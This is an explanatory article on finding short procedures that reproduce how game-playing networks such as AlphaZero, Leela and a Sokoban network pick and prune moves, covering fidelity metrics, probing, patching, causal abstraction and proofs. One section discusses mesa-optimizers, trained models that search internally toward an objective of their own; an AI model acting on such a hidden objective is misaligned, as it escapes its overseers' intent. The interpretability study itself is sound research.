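# Short procedural explanations of how trained neural networks choose and discard candidate actions

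## What a network chooses, and what a short procedure would have to explain

A short procedural explanation of a neural network is a list of steps that reproduces the network's choices and is brief enough for a person to follow or a small program to run. Researchers look for such explanations mostly in networks that play board games or solve puzzles, where the rules are exact and anyone can list the available actions. A trained network gets from a position to a move through millions of arithmetic operations on numbers learned in training. Researchers don't yet know how much of that arithmetic can be described by a procedure short enough for a player to write on a card, such as listing some moves, dropping the poor ones, checking the opponent's reply to the rest, and playing the best that remains.

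### A policy and a value

The usual starting point is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as a function, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the board position. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v estimates how the game will end, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A network that turns a situation into probabilities over the available actions is called a policy network, and v is called a value estimate. For some position, AlphaZero's network might put 60% on a knight move, 25% on a pawn push and the remaining 15% across thirty other moves, with a value of 0.3, meaning that the side to move stands somewhat better.

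Much of the research uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine with a similar design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. The network scores every pair of start and destination squares, rules out the illegal pairs, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run through the layers, from board to probabilities. The simplest way to play with such a network is to take the most probable move.

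An outside program can also use a network's value estimates to pick moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. In one of their designs, a program tries each legal move (about 30 in a typical position), gets the network's value for the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off by the network's estimate. The program does the one-move lookahead, since the network receives only one position at a time.

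### Search around the network and search inside it

The strongest engines run their networks many times before choosing a move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes AlphaZero's two components, a network and a separate program that calls it repeatedly. The program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses repeated simulations to build a tree of positions that could arise from the current one. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have had few visits, that the network's policy rates as probable, and that have led to good values in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it and uses the resulting value to update the average values of the moves that led there. After some hundreds of simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often it visited each option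 from the current position.

This outer search makes the networks much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with the same networks with and without it, and computed Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results. AlphaZero's policy network rated 1777 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela's ratings were 2292 without search and 2858 with it.

The outer search is already a short procedure, written by people and summarized in the paragraph above. But every simulation depends on the network's probabilities and values, so describing the search leaves the network's own choice unexplained. The search can also hide what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compares the normal Leela network with a version whose policy comes from the layer before the last. On solved puzzles, the altered version found the right move 76.7% of the time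 when the search was allowed one position, 98.6% with 8 positions, and 99.6% with 32. Observing only the full engine would miss most of the difference between the two networks, which is a good reason to study the single pass by itself.

What makes the single pass interesting is how the network learns. After each self-play game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

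together with a term that keeps the parameters small. Here z is the actual result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search's attention that went to move a. The first part pulls the value estimate towards real outcomes. The second pulls the policy towards whatever the tree search ended up preferring. So the network learns to output, in one pass, roughly what a search of hundreds of positions would have recommended.

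In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) put the best chess networks of this type at up to human master strength without any outer search. They avoid the word "grandmaster" with good reason, because the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people in online blitz games but only 2299 in an engine tournament. A network's ability to play at this level in one pass does not show whether it runs something like a search across its layers or has learned an enormous stock of patterns that usually accompany the moves a search would select.

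The phrase "internal search" has another use that can mislead. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls a search external when an outside controller runs it, and internal when a language model writes out the whole tree, with positions and values, as text within one call. Such a call takes many forward passes, one for each token. Anyone can read the resulting tree, whereas a search within a single forward pass leaves no such record.

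### Candidates, pruning, look-ahead and plans

A candidate action is an action that a player or program selects for evaluation before it chooses. Pruning means dropping a candidate, or a partly worked-out plan, from further consideration. Both are easy to observe in a tree search, because the program can log every position it visits, but not in a forward pass. A policy network gives every legal move some probability, and a probability of 0.1% could mean that the network evaluated the move and rejected it, or that none of its layers computed anything specific to that move. A move that the network doesn't choose may also have come close to being chosen. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, the winning move was its second choice.

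A heuristic is a rule that scores or picks an action from features of the present situation without examining later ones. The 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish used a large one. It counted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Silver and colleagues note that engine builders trust this raw score only in "quiet" positions, where no captures or checks are pending. In other positions, the score can be very good even when the next move will ruin the position.

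Look-ahead is the use of information about later moves to choose the present one. It can follow a single line of play: I go here, the opponent must take, then I give mate. Search requires several possible plans, an evaluation of each, and a selection among them. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela uses look-ahead on difficult puzzles, but say that they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that it does consider several move sequences, though how it looks ahead varies a good deal with the position.

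*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definitions. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can read the future actions from the network's internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if editing that state changes the network's later actions to match the edited plan. The paper defines a search algorithm as a process that generates multiple partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

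Someone can have a plan without having searched for it. A commuter who knows the way home has a sequence of future actions in mind but has not compared it with any alternatives. The distinction matters in practice because evidence for a plan is easier to get than evidence for search. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, report strong evidence of planning in their network but very little of search.

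### Three moves

For example, a player has three moves, A, B and C, and at first sight scores them 5, 4 and 1. A pruning rule drops any move that scores more than 2 below the best, so it drops C. The player then works out the opponent's best reply to A and to B.

| Move | Score at first sight | Pruning rule | Worth after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | keep | 0 |
| B | 4 | keep | 3 |
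| C | 1 | drop | not examined |

The procedure plays B. A player who trusts first impressions plays A.

The rule is a simplified version of one that psychologists use to model people. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of how people play four-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses. The model prunes every move that scores below the best move's score minus a threshold. It can also produce a reversal like the one between A and B. In an example from *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023), a move scores 2.3 until the opponent's reply cuts its score to 0.3, which leaves another move ahead at 1.8.

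Pruning by first impressions can discard the best move. The four-in-a-row model never reconsiders a pruned move, even if the remaining moves turn out to be worse than that move first looked. If the opponent's reply had reduced B to 0 as well, C would still be excluded with its value of 1, even though it might have been a sacrifice that wins the game. Human participants in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* also pruned in a way that made them overlook the opponent's winning moves. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had opened up, but in the endgames tested this habit still did better than the alternatives.

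Suppose an observer sees only that the player chose B. At least two other procedures would have made the same choice. One looks ahead only along the favourite, A, finds that it doesn't work, and plays the runner-up, B, without checking it. This is hardly search, since it never compares two worked-out lines. The other, without looking ahead, applies a rule against putting a piece where a pawn can take it. The rule happens to exclude A, and B has the highest score of the remaining moves.

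More positions would help the observer. In a position where B was worth −2 after the best reply, the original procedure would return to A, while the one that checks only the favourite move would still play B. But no number of positions can separate some procedures. Conventional engines use a safe kind of pruning called alpha-beta. Once the player knows that B is worth 3, it goes through the replies to A one at a time and stops at the first that leaves A worth less than 3, because further replies could only make A worse. A player who examines every reply to A does more work but, ties aside, plays the same move in every position, so even perfect agreement on moves does not reveal how a player chose them.

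### Three demands on an explanation

The question is whether any procedure is short, predicts the network's choices as well as a far larger description does, and describes what the network does internally. A procedure can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the other two.

The length of a procedure has to include whatever produces the scores it uses. Length can seem easy to compare, since the four-in-a-row model has ten adjustable numbers for each person and AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million. But the three-move procedure takes only a few lines to write down, and those lines don't specify where the scores 5, 4 and 1 come from. If they come from the network's own value estimate, the procedure contains the entire network.

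The second demand is fidelity, the match between predicted and actual choices, whether or not those choices are good. A procedure that plays better than the network is a worse explanation of it, because it doesn't reproduce the network's blunders. Fidelity should be compared with that of a larger description because a raw percentage means little alone. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained larger and larger networks to predict people's moves in four-in-a-row, until added size stopped helping. The largest predicted 41.71% of moves, which is probably close to the best possible with such variable players. They used this figure as an upper limit for judging their short model, which fell clearly below it. By contrast, if a network always plays its most probable move, a copy of it predicts every choice, so every miss by a short procedure is due to something the procedure left out. There are several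 ways to score these misses, and they can give conflicting results.

Third, the steps of the procedure must correspond to something in the network. If the three-move procedure were a true account, the network's activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass) should contain a quantity that represents A's value after the reply, and changing that quantity should change the move. The alpha-beta case shows that a procedure could predict every choice without meeting this requirement.

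A procedure can also describe a network's internals correctly and still predict the wrong move. Miłosz and colleagues cite work on a smaller relative of their chess network in which, on puzzles with one winning move, the middle layers often arrive at that move and the final layer then replaces it with a safer one. In these cases, a procedure that covered only the look-ahead in the middle layers would predict the winning move, but the network plays the safer one.

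## How to measure whether a procedure matches a network

### Agreement on actions

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to count. A researcher shows the network N situations, records its action aᵢ in each situation sᵢ, and compares it with the procedure's action m(sᵢ):

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[m(sᵢ) = aᵢ].

The bracket is 1 when the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) use this measure on simulated creatures that wander over a grid and eat grass, in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*. A network with 300 adjustable weights picks each creature's action from five options. For one creature, they found a short formula that moves it left, up or right, whichever way has the most grass. If the creature's age (scaled from 0 to 1) exceeds all three grass readings, the formula moves it down instead. The formula chose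 the same action as the network in all but 3 of 512 situations.

A match rate like 99% should be compared with a baseline. This creature's most common action made up 27% of its choices, so a procedure that always named that action would score 27%. If a network picked one action 98% of the time, such a procedure would score 98% without explaining anything. The match rate also depends on which situations are tested. Wang and colleagues drew theirs at random instead of taking them from the creature's life, and a procedure that matches the network on one set of inputs may fail on another. Rare mismatches also add up over a game. If a procedure matches 99% of a chess network's moves and its misses are independent, about a third of 40-move games will contain at least one miss.

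Agreement only looks at the chosen action, while a policy network gives a probability to every action. Write p(a|s) for the network's probability of action a in situation s, and q(a|s) for the procedure's. The log-likelihood of the network's choices is

L = Σᵢ log₂ q(aᵢ|sᵢ).

The log-likelihood is never positive, and values nearer zero are better. If the network chooses an action to which the procedure gave a probability of one half, that action scores −1 bit. An action given a probability of one in a thousand scores about −10 bits. A single chosen action with probability zero makes the whole score negative infinity, so anyone who scores a rigid rule this way has to allow it a small error rate.

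The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two whole distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a|s) log₂ [p(a|s) / q(a|s)].

It is zero when the distributions are identical. These measures can disagree about which of two procedures is better, even in a single position:

| | A | B | C | Same top move as the network | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 50% | 45% | 5% | | |
| Procedure 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% | yes | 1.00 bits |
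| Procedure 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% | no | 0.01 bits |

Procedure 2 gets the network's top move wrong but matches its probabilities almost perfectly. Procedure 1 is the better predictor if the network always plays its top move, but Procedure 2 is much better if the network draws its moves at random according to its probabilities, or if a tree search uses those probabilities.

### How much there is to predict

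No procedure can predict every choice of a network that draws its moves at random. If the probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. If p is the network's distribution over moves and q is the procedure's prediction of it, the expected log loss in bits for one choice is the entropy of p, which measures the network's randomness, plus the divergence D(p‖q), which measures the mismatch between q and p. A better procedure can reduce only the divergence.

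A researcher can calculate this ceiling from the network's probabilities, but has to estimate it if only a record of moves is available, perhaps from a network combined with a randomized search. This is usually done by training a large flexible model on some of the choices and testing how well it predicts the rest, as Kuperwajs and colleagues did with human moves. The estimate tends to be too low, because a larger model or more data might give better predictions. The flexible model and the procedure also need the same inputs. If the model is given the previous moves of the game and the procedure gets only the board, the model may predict better just because it has more information.

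### Playing well is a different thing

Reward and win rate are easy to measure, but they are poor substitutes for fidelity. Two chess programs can each beat a third in half their games while disagreeing on most moves. A procedure can also copy nearly every move of a strong network and still lose most of its games if the few moves it gets wrong come when a piece is under attack.

Wang and colleagues used the rule "go to the square with the most grass", which they had not fitted to any creature, to retrain the creatures' networks during their lives. In 32 runs of a small environment, the creatures seemed to live longer, but the effect disappeared with a larger environment and a wider range of formulas. A researcher who judged explanations by lifespan in the small environment would have rated this rule highly, whether or not it described what the original networks were doing.

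### The cost of a longer procedure

A longer procedure can nearly always match more of the network's choices, since it can list exceptions. Description length accounts for both length and fit by adding the bits needed to write down the procedure to the bits needed to recover the network's actual choices from the procedure's predictions. The second term is the negative log-likelihood.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 choices, each among four moves. Listing them in a plain table takes 2 bits per choice, or 2,000 bits. A 500-bit procedure predicts the network's move correctly 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, the other three moves are equally likely. Encoding a choice takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, when the prediction is right and log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, when it is wrong. The 900 correct predictions and 100 misses therefore take about 628 bits. A second procedure is 1,500 bits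 long and is right 99% of the time, so encoding the choices takes only about 97 bits.

| | Procedure | 1,000 choices | Total | Total for 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | none | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Right 90% of the time | 500 | 628 | 1,128 | 6,775 |
| Right 99% of the time | 1,500 | 97 | 1,597 | 2,466 |

The shorter procedure scores better with 1,000 choices but much worse with 10,000, and the order changes at about 1,900. The best short explanation therefore depends on how many choices it has to cover. With enough data, the network itself scores best. A complete copy of a million-parameter network, at 16 bits per parameter, scores better than the 99% procedure after roughly 166 million choices. The formula doesn't account for whether a person could follow the explanation, so any preference for that has to be added separately.

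The count also depends on the language. Wang and colleagues' formula language has a single symbol for "whichever of these is largest", so the rule about the most grass takes six symbols, but it would take more in a language without that symbol. The symbol counts of two procedures are comparable only if the researcher fixed the language beforehand and used it for both.

A short procedure can also take a long time to carry out. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay, separates procedures that a person could carry out in reasonable time from those that a person could carry out in principle, with enough paper, after a few hours of study. Monte Carlo tree search falls in the second group. The essay also describes a way to measure the simplicity of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-no questions, by counting the average number of questions before the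 answer. By this measure, a huge tree can count as simple if most inputs reach an answer after two or three questions.

### Tests on the inside of the network

All of these measures use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they can miss differences in how networks compute the same answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 small networks trained to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

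The three-move procedure, for example, plays B because the opponent's reply cuts A's worth to 0. For the internal tests of this procedure, we would look in the network for A's worth after the reply.

A researcher can use a probe to test whether the network computes A's true worth after the reply. She runs the network on many positions, saves the activations of one layer, labels each position with that worth, and trains a small model to predict the label from the activations. If the network never computes A's worth, the probe should do badly on new positions. But a powerful probe may still do well, because the activations also encode the board and the probe can learn to work out the reply itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to guard against this. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random number attached to each word in a language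 task. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its success reflects its own capacity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list control tasks among several remedies and say that the field never settled how powerful a probe should be.

Even a sound probe shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to change the moves of a Sokoban network by editing its activations along the directions that probes had found. The edits produced the intended action 82.5% of the time with the probe for box movements, but only 20.7% of the time with the probe for the player's own movements. When they instead edited channels (grids of activations, one value per square) that they had identified as holding the player's path, the figure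 was 53.2%, so the probe had mostly found something that predicts the player's path rather than what determines it. They attribute the remaining shortfall to the fact that these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a part, usually by setting its activations to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that 59 channels held the plan, then erased what those channels had stored from earlier time steps. The share of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased did not fully explain the difference. If they had been wrong about where the plan was, erasing either group of 37 should have had similar effects.

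The damage caused by setting a part to zero doesn't show what the part computes. If the part is never zero in normal use, the network may also fail for reasons unrelated to the procedure. Researchers can instead use an average value or one from another input, but the choice of replacement can change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method.

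Activation patching replaces a value with one copied from another run instead of deleting it. Suppose the opponent's good reply to A is illegal in a second position, so A is worth 6 there. The researcher runs the network on this second position, saves the activations that supposedly hold A's worth, and pastes them into a run on the first position. The network should switch from B to A. If it still plays B, either those activations don't hold A's worth or the network doesn't use it to choose.

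### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Patching tests a whole procedure when the procedure predicts the result of every swap. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a procedure whose input is four digits, each 0 or 1. The procedure checks whether the first two digits match, then whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two answers are the same. For 1, 1, 0, 1 the answers are yes and no, and for 0, 1, 1, 1 they are no and yes, so the output is 0 in both cases. If the first answer for 1, 1, 0, 1 is replaced with the first answer for 0, 1, 1, 1, both answers are no and the procedure outputs 1.

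The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, called an interchange intervention, by moving the activations that supposedly hold the first answer. An output of 1 is good evidence for the procedure, since neither input gives 1 without the swap. Another procedure, which counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is even, also gives the right output for all 16 inputs, but it never compares the first two values. A network that worked by counting would pass any behavioural test, but we would have no reason to expect it to pass this one.

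The general condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the procedure, i is a change made inside the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the procedure, and τ translates states of the network into states of the procedure. Changing the network and then translating the result must lead to the same place as translating the change and running the procedure. In practice researchers sample many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share in which the network's output is what the procedure predicts.

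Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests a hypothesis by changing what the hypothesis says should make no difference to the network's choices. The researcher replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In the chess example, the activations for A's worth could come from any position where A is also worth 0 after the reply, however different the board. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out get activations from random positions. If the network's choices collapse, the replaced activations carried something that the procedure left out. A hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters always passes, because it allows no replacements. Causal scrubbing therefore doesn't favor shorter procedures unless the researcher adds a separate penalty for length.

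### Scoring length and accuracy together

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) penalize long explanations by turning explanations into proofs. Each proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. A good explanation should permit a short proof with b close to the true accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. These networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

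| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible sequence | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a theorem that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the full sequence they came from. It needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof uses more of the explanation and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

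They also found that proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. The relation was moderate, accounting for 41% of the variation in the clearest case. Still, it suggests that the guarantee can be used to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

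These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy, which is not quite the same as fidelity to a procedure. In this task the proposed procedure, "name the largest number", always gives the correct answer, so a network that is 95% accurate also agrees with the procedure 95% of the time. In chess, a procedure's move would not always be the correct one, so accuracy and agreement could differ. The theorem allows any score, so a researcher could score the network against the procedure's move instead of the correct one, but Gross and colleagues tried only accuracy.

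The larger obstacle is noise. Each of the network's matrices contains small irregularities that the explanation ignores. In reality they mostly fail to add up, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination, and some of the shorter proofs guarantee almost nothing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Jacob Hilton set out its alternative in 2024, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A heuristic explanation assumes that no structure exists beyond what someone has pointed out, makes a best guess on that basis, and stays open to revision. Surprise accounting scores it in bits:

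total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) bits, and the total of explanation and surprise drops to about 107. Describing how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond adds 15 bits and reduces the surprise by almost exactly as much. Another 7 bits are needed to state that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. Together, these observations imply that one half is the exact negation of the other. The OR of a value and its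 negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total is the 23 bits of explanation.

The sum has the same form as description length, but it measures a different kind of explanation. The one-line program "answer TRUE" describes the outputs perfectly and is probably shorter than 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why this circuit always outputs TRUE. The 23-bit explanation shows that the guarantee depends on how the gates are paired, so a reader would know to check again if one of the gates changed.

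ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the network that identifies the largest number, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did. ARC planned to find such explanations automatically for realistic networks but had not yet done so. They would be useful partly because sampling misses rare events. A procedure that matches the network on 1,000 sampled positions could still disagree with it on about one position in 330. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that examining a network's internals is more promising for events too rare to appear in a random sample.

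### When many explanations pass

Multiple procedures could pass all of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that perfectly reproduce its output when the rest is removed. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 readings.

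One study started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched a network for places where interchange interventions gave perfect scores. It found 159, with at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

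Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem with the translation between network and procedure. Researchers usually find this translation by training and restrict it to linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but can't bend it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched to any network that solves it. The most important assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input, because a sufficiently complex map can then recover the input and perform the computation attributed to the network.

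In one experiment, researchers used flexible maps to align a simple algorithm with language models on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The alignment scores were near perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A researcher who saw only the score would have concluded that an untrained network implements the algorithm.

One reply is to keep the maps linear. With linear maps, scores rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction formally, and some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some join unrelated features into a false causal path, so that the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether its verb is singular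 or plural.

Testing the map on new inputs is a more promising check. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with another set.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two smallest explanations, so size gives no reason to prefer either one.

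Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. That is enough for forecasting moves, but not for determining whether the network considered a move and dropped it, because two procedures that forecast the same moves can differ on that point.

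## Arguments for and against expecting a short procedure

When several procedures fit the same evidence, it helps to know which kind training was likely to produce. There are theoretical arguments both for and against expecting a short one.

### A search routine is shorter than a table of moves

A program that works out the consequences of chess moves can be much shorter than a book of good openings and, given enough time, might recommend the same moves. This example comes from *Searching for Search*, an online essay from Conjecture, a research company. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller argument. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training tends to produce simple models, partly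 because designers penalize large parameters or make parts of a network share weights, and partly because neural networks seem to fit simple functions more readily even without a penalty. A search routine is simple in this sense because training has to encode only how to find a good move, not the move for every position.

One argument for expecting a short procedure uses the example of a single long maze. A list of every turn takes many bits and works only in that maze, whereas a path-finding program is short and solves any maze. If training selects strongly enough for short programs, it could produce the path-finder even though it used only one maze. The argument doesn't apply to every task. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so using search wouldn't make the program shorter.

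Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the variety of situations. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and the task has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x). Training has to divide the rest among all N situations, but the network can direct its own search at the situation in front of it. Each situation therefore gets

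(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. For illustration, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation | Bits without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, search barely helps when there are ten situations but accounts for all of the performance when there are a thousand. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Chess has far more positions than any network could memorize, but they share patterns such as forks and pins, so the effective number of situations, N, is much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague.

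### What search costs

Search takes time whenever the network runs, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor useful heuristics worked out during training. Even without a penalty, developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so most of the optimization can happen during training. Hubinger and colleagues even offer the speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

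Training also has to be able to produce the search routine. It changes the network in small steps, each of which should improve performance. A partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all, whereas a heuristic can start helping straight away.

The simplicity argument also assumes that a network can reuse what it has learned, as a program can store one evaluation function and call it thousands of times. A transformer layer applies the same weights to every part of its input, so it can run the same check on all 64 squares of a chessboard at once. But each layer has its own weights. As *Searching for Search* points out, a network that needs the evaluation in both layer 5 and layer 9 of a search has to learn it twice. A routine that takes a million bits and runs at six successive stages would take six million bits in a transformer, but only one million in a recurrent network,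 which applies the same weights repeatedly. The case for search is therefore stronger for the recurrent Sokoban network than for Leela's network.

### A readable tree with an unreadable evaluation

Even if a network searches, its search may be the easy part to describe. Jan Kulveit argues this in *Limits to Legibility*, using the example of AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero. Anyone can read AlphaGo's tree search, since it supports a move with a sequence of board positions. But the network's evaluation of each position depends on the combined experience of a huge number of games, in a way that is extremely hard to explain. Kulveit concludes that the readable part leaves out what matters most.

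One reader objected in the comments on *Limits to Legibility* that a full tree is also far too large for a person to read. The reply was that people can prune a tree to a few lines of play and still follow it, but can't do the same with the network's arithmetic.

A few readable lines of play can mislead. Kulveit notes that a programmer could easily make AlphaGo display some continuations that happen to agree with the network's judgement, and these might convince a player without revealing why the network rated the position highly. He compares this to people who reach a conclusion by intuition, produce an argument for it afterwards, and keep the conclusion when someone refutes the argument. The comparison suggests testing a line of play offered as the reason for a network's move by blocking the information about that line inside the network. If the network still chooses the same move, the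 line wasn't the reason for it.

A short search loop around an unexplained evaluation function is only a partial explanation, but it can still be useful. If the loop is right, it identifies the later positions that affect the choice of move, and it predicts that the move will change if their evaluations change enough. Someone still has to run the network to find out what those evaluations will be in a new position.

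How much a short description of a search leaves out depends on how far the search goes. A very short program could follow every line of a chess game to the end and evaluate the results using only the rules for wins, draws and losses, but no computer could finish running it. The earlier a search stops, the more knowledge its evaluation must contain, and a network that chooses a move in one pass has to stop very early.

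In one sense, even the evaluation has a short description. The rules of the game, the layout of the network, the training program and its random seed would let someone recreate the network exactly, at least on hardware that always rounds numbers the same way. This is a poor explanation, because the only way to get a prediction from it is to repeat the training. The legibility argument depends only on the evaluation having no short description that a person could use.

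### The limit from depth

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, whereas an ordinary chess program can search until it reaches a quiet position. Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for every position, so any search inside it must either stop early or be unrolled, with a separate copy of the loop's steps for each repetition. "Repeat until done" becomes "repeat up to k times". This is still a short procedure, but a researcher who leaves out the limit will expect the network to solve problems that it can't.

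The number of positions is also a problem. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead (one by each side) gives 900 positions, and looking four ahead gives 810,000. A network could evaluate them in parallel only if its layers were wide enough to hold them all, so it would probably have to drop most candidates early or never generate them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of its input can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether the number of ones among its inputs is above or below some threshold, and the longest chain of gates doesn't get longer as the input grows. Under standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory, these transformers can't solve general planning problems exactly. *The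 Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) reports a related proof that good decisions in certain sequential problems require serial computation. But Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies only to sufficiently large inputs. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so their theorem doesn't rule out any particular procedure for choosing a chess move.

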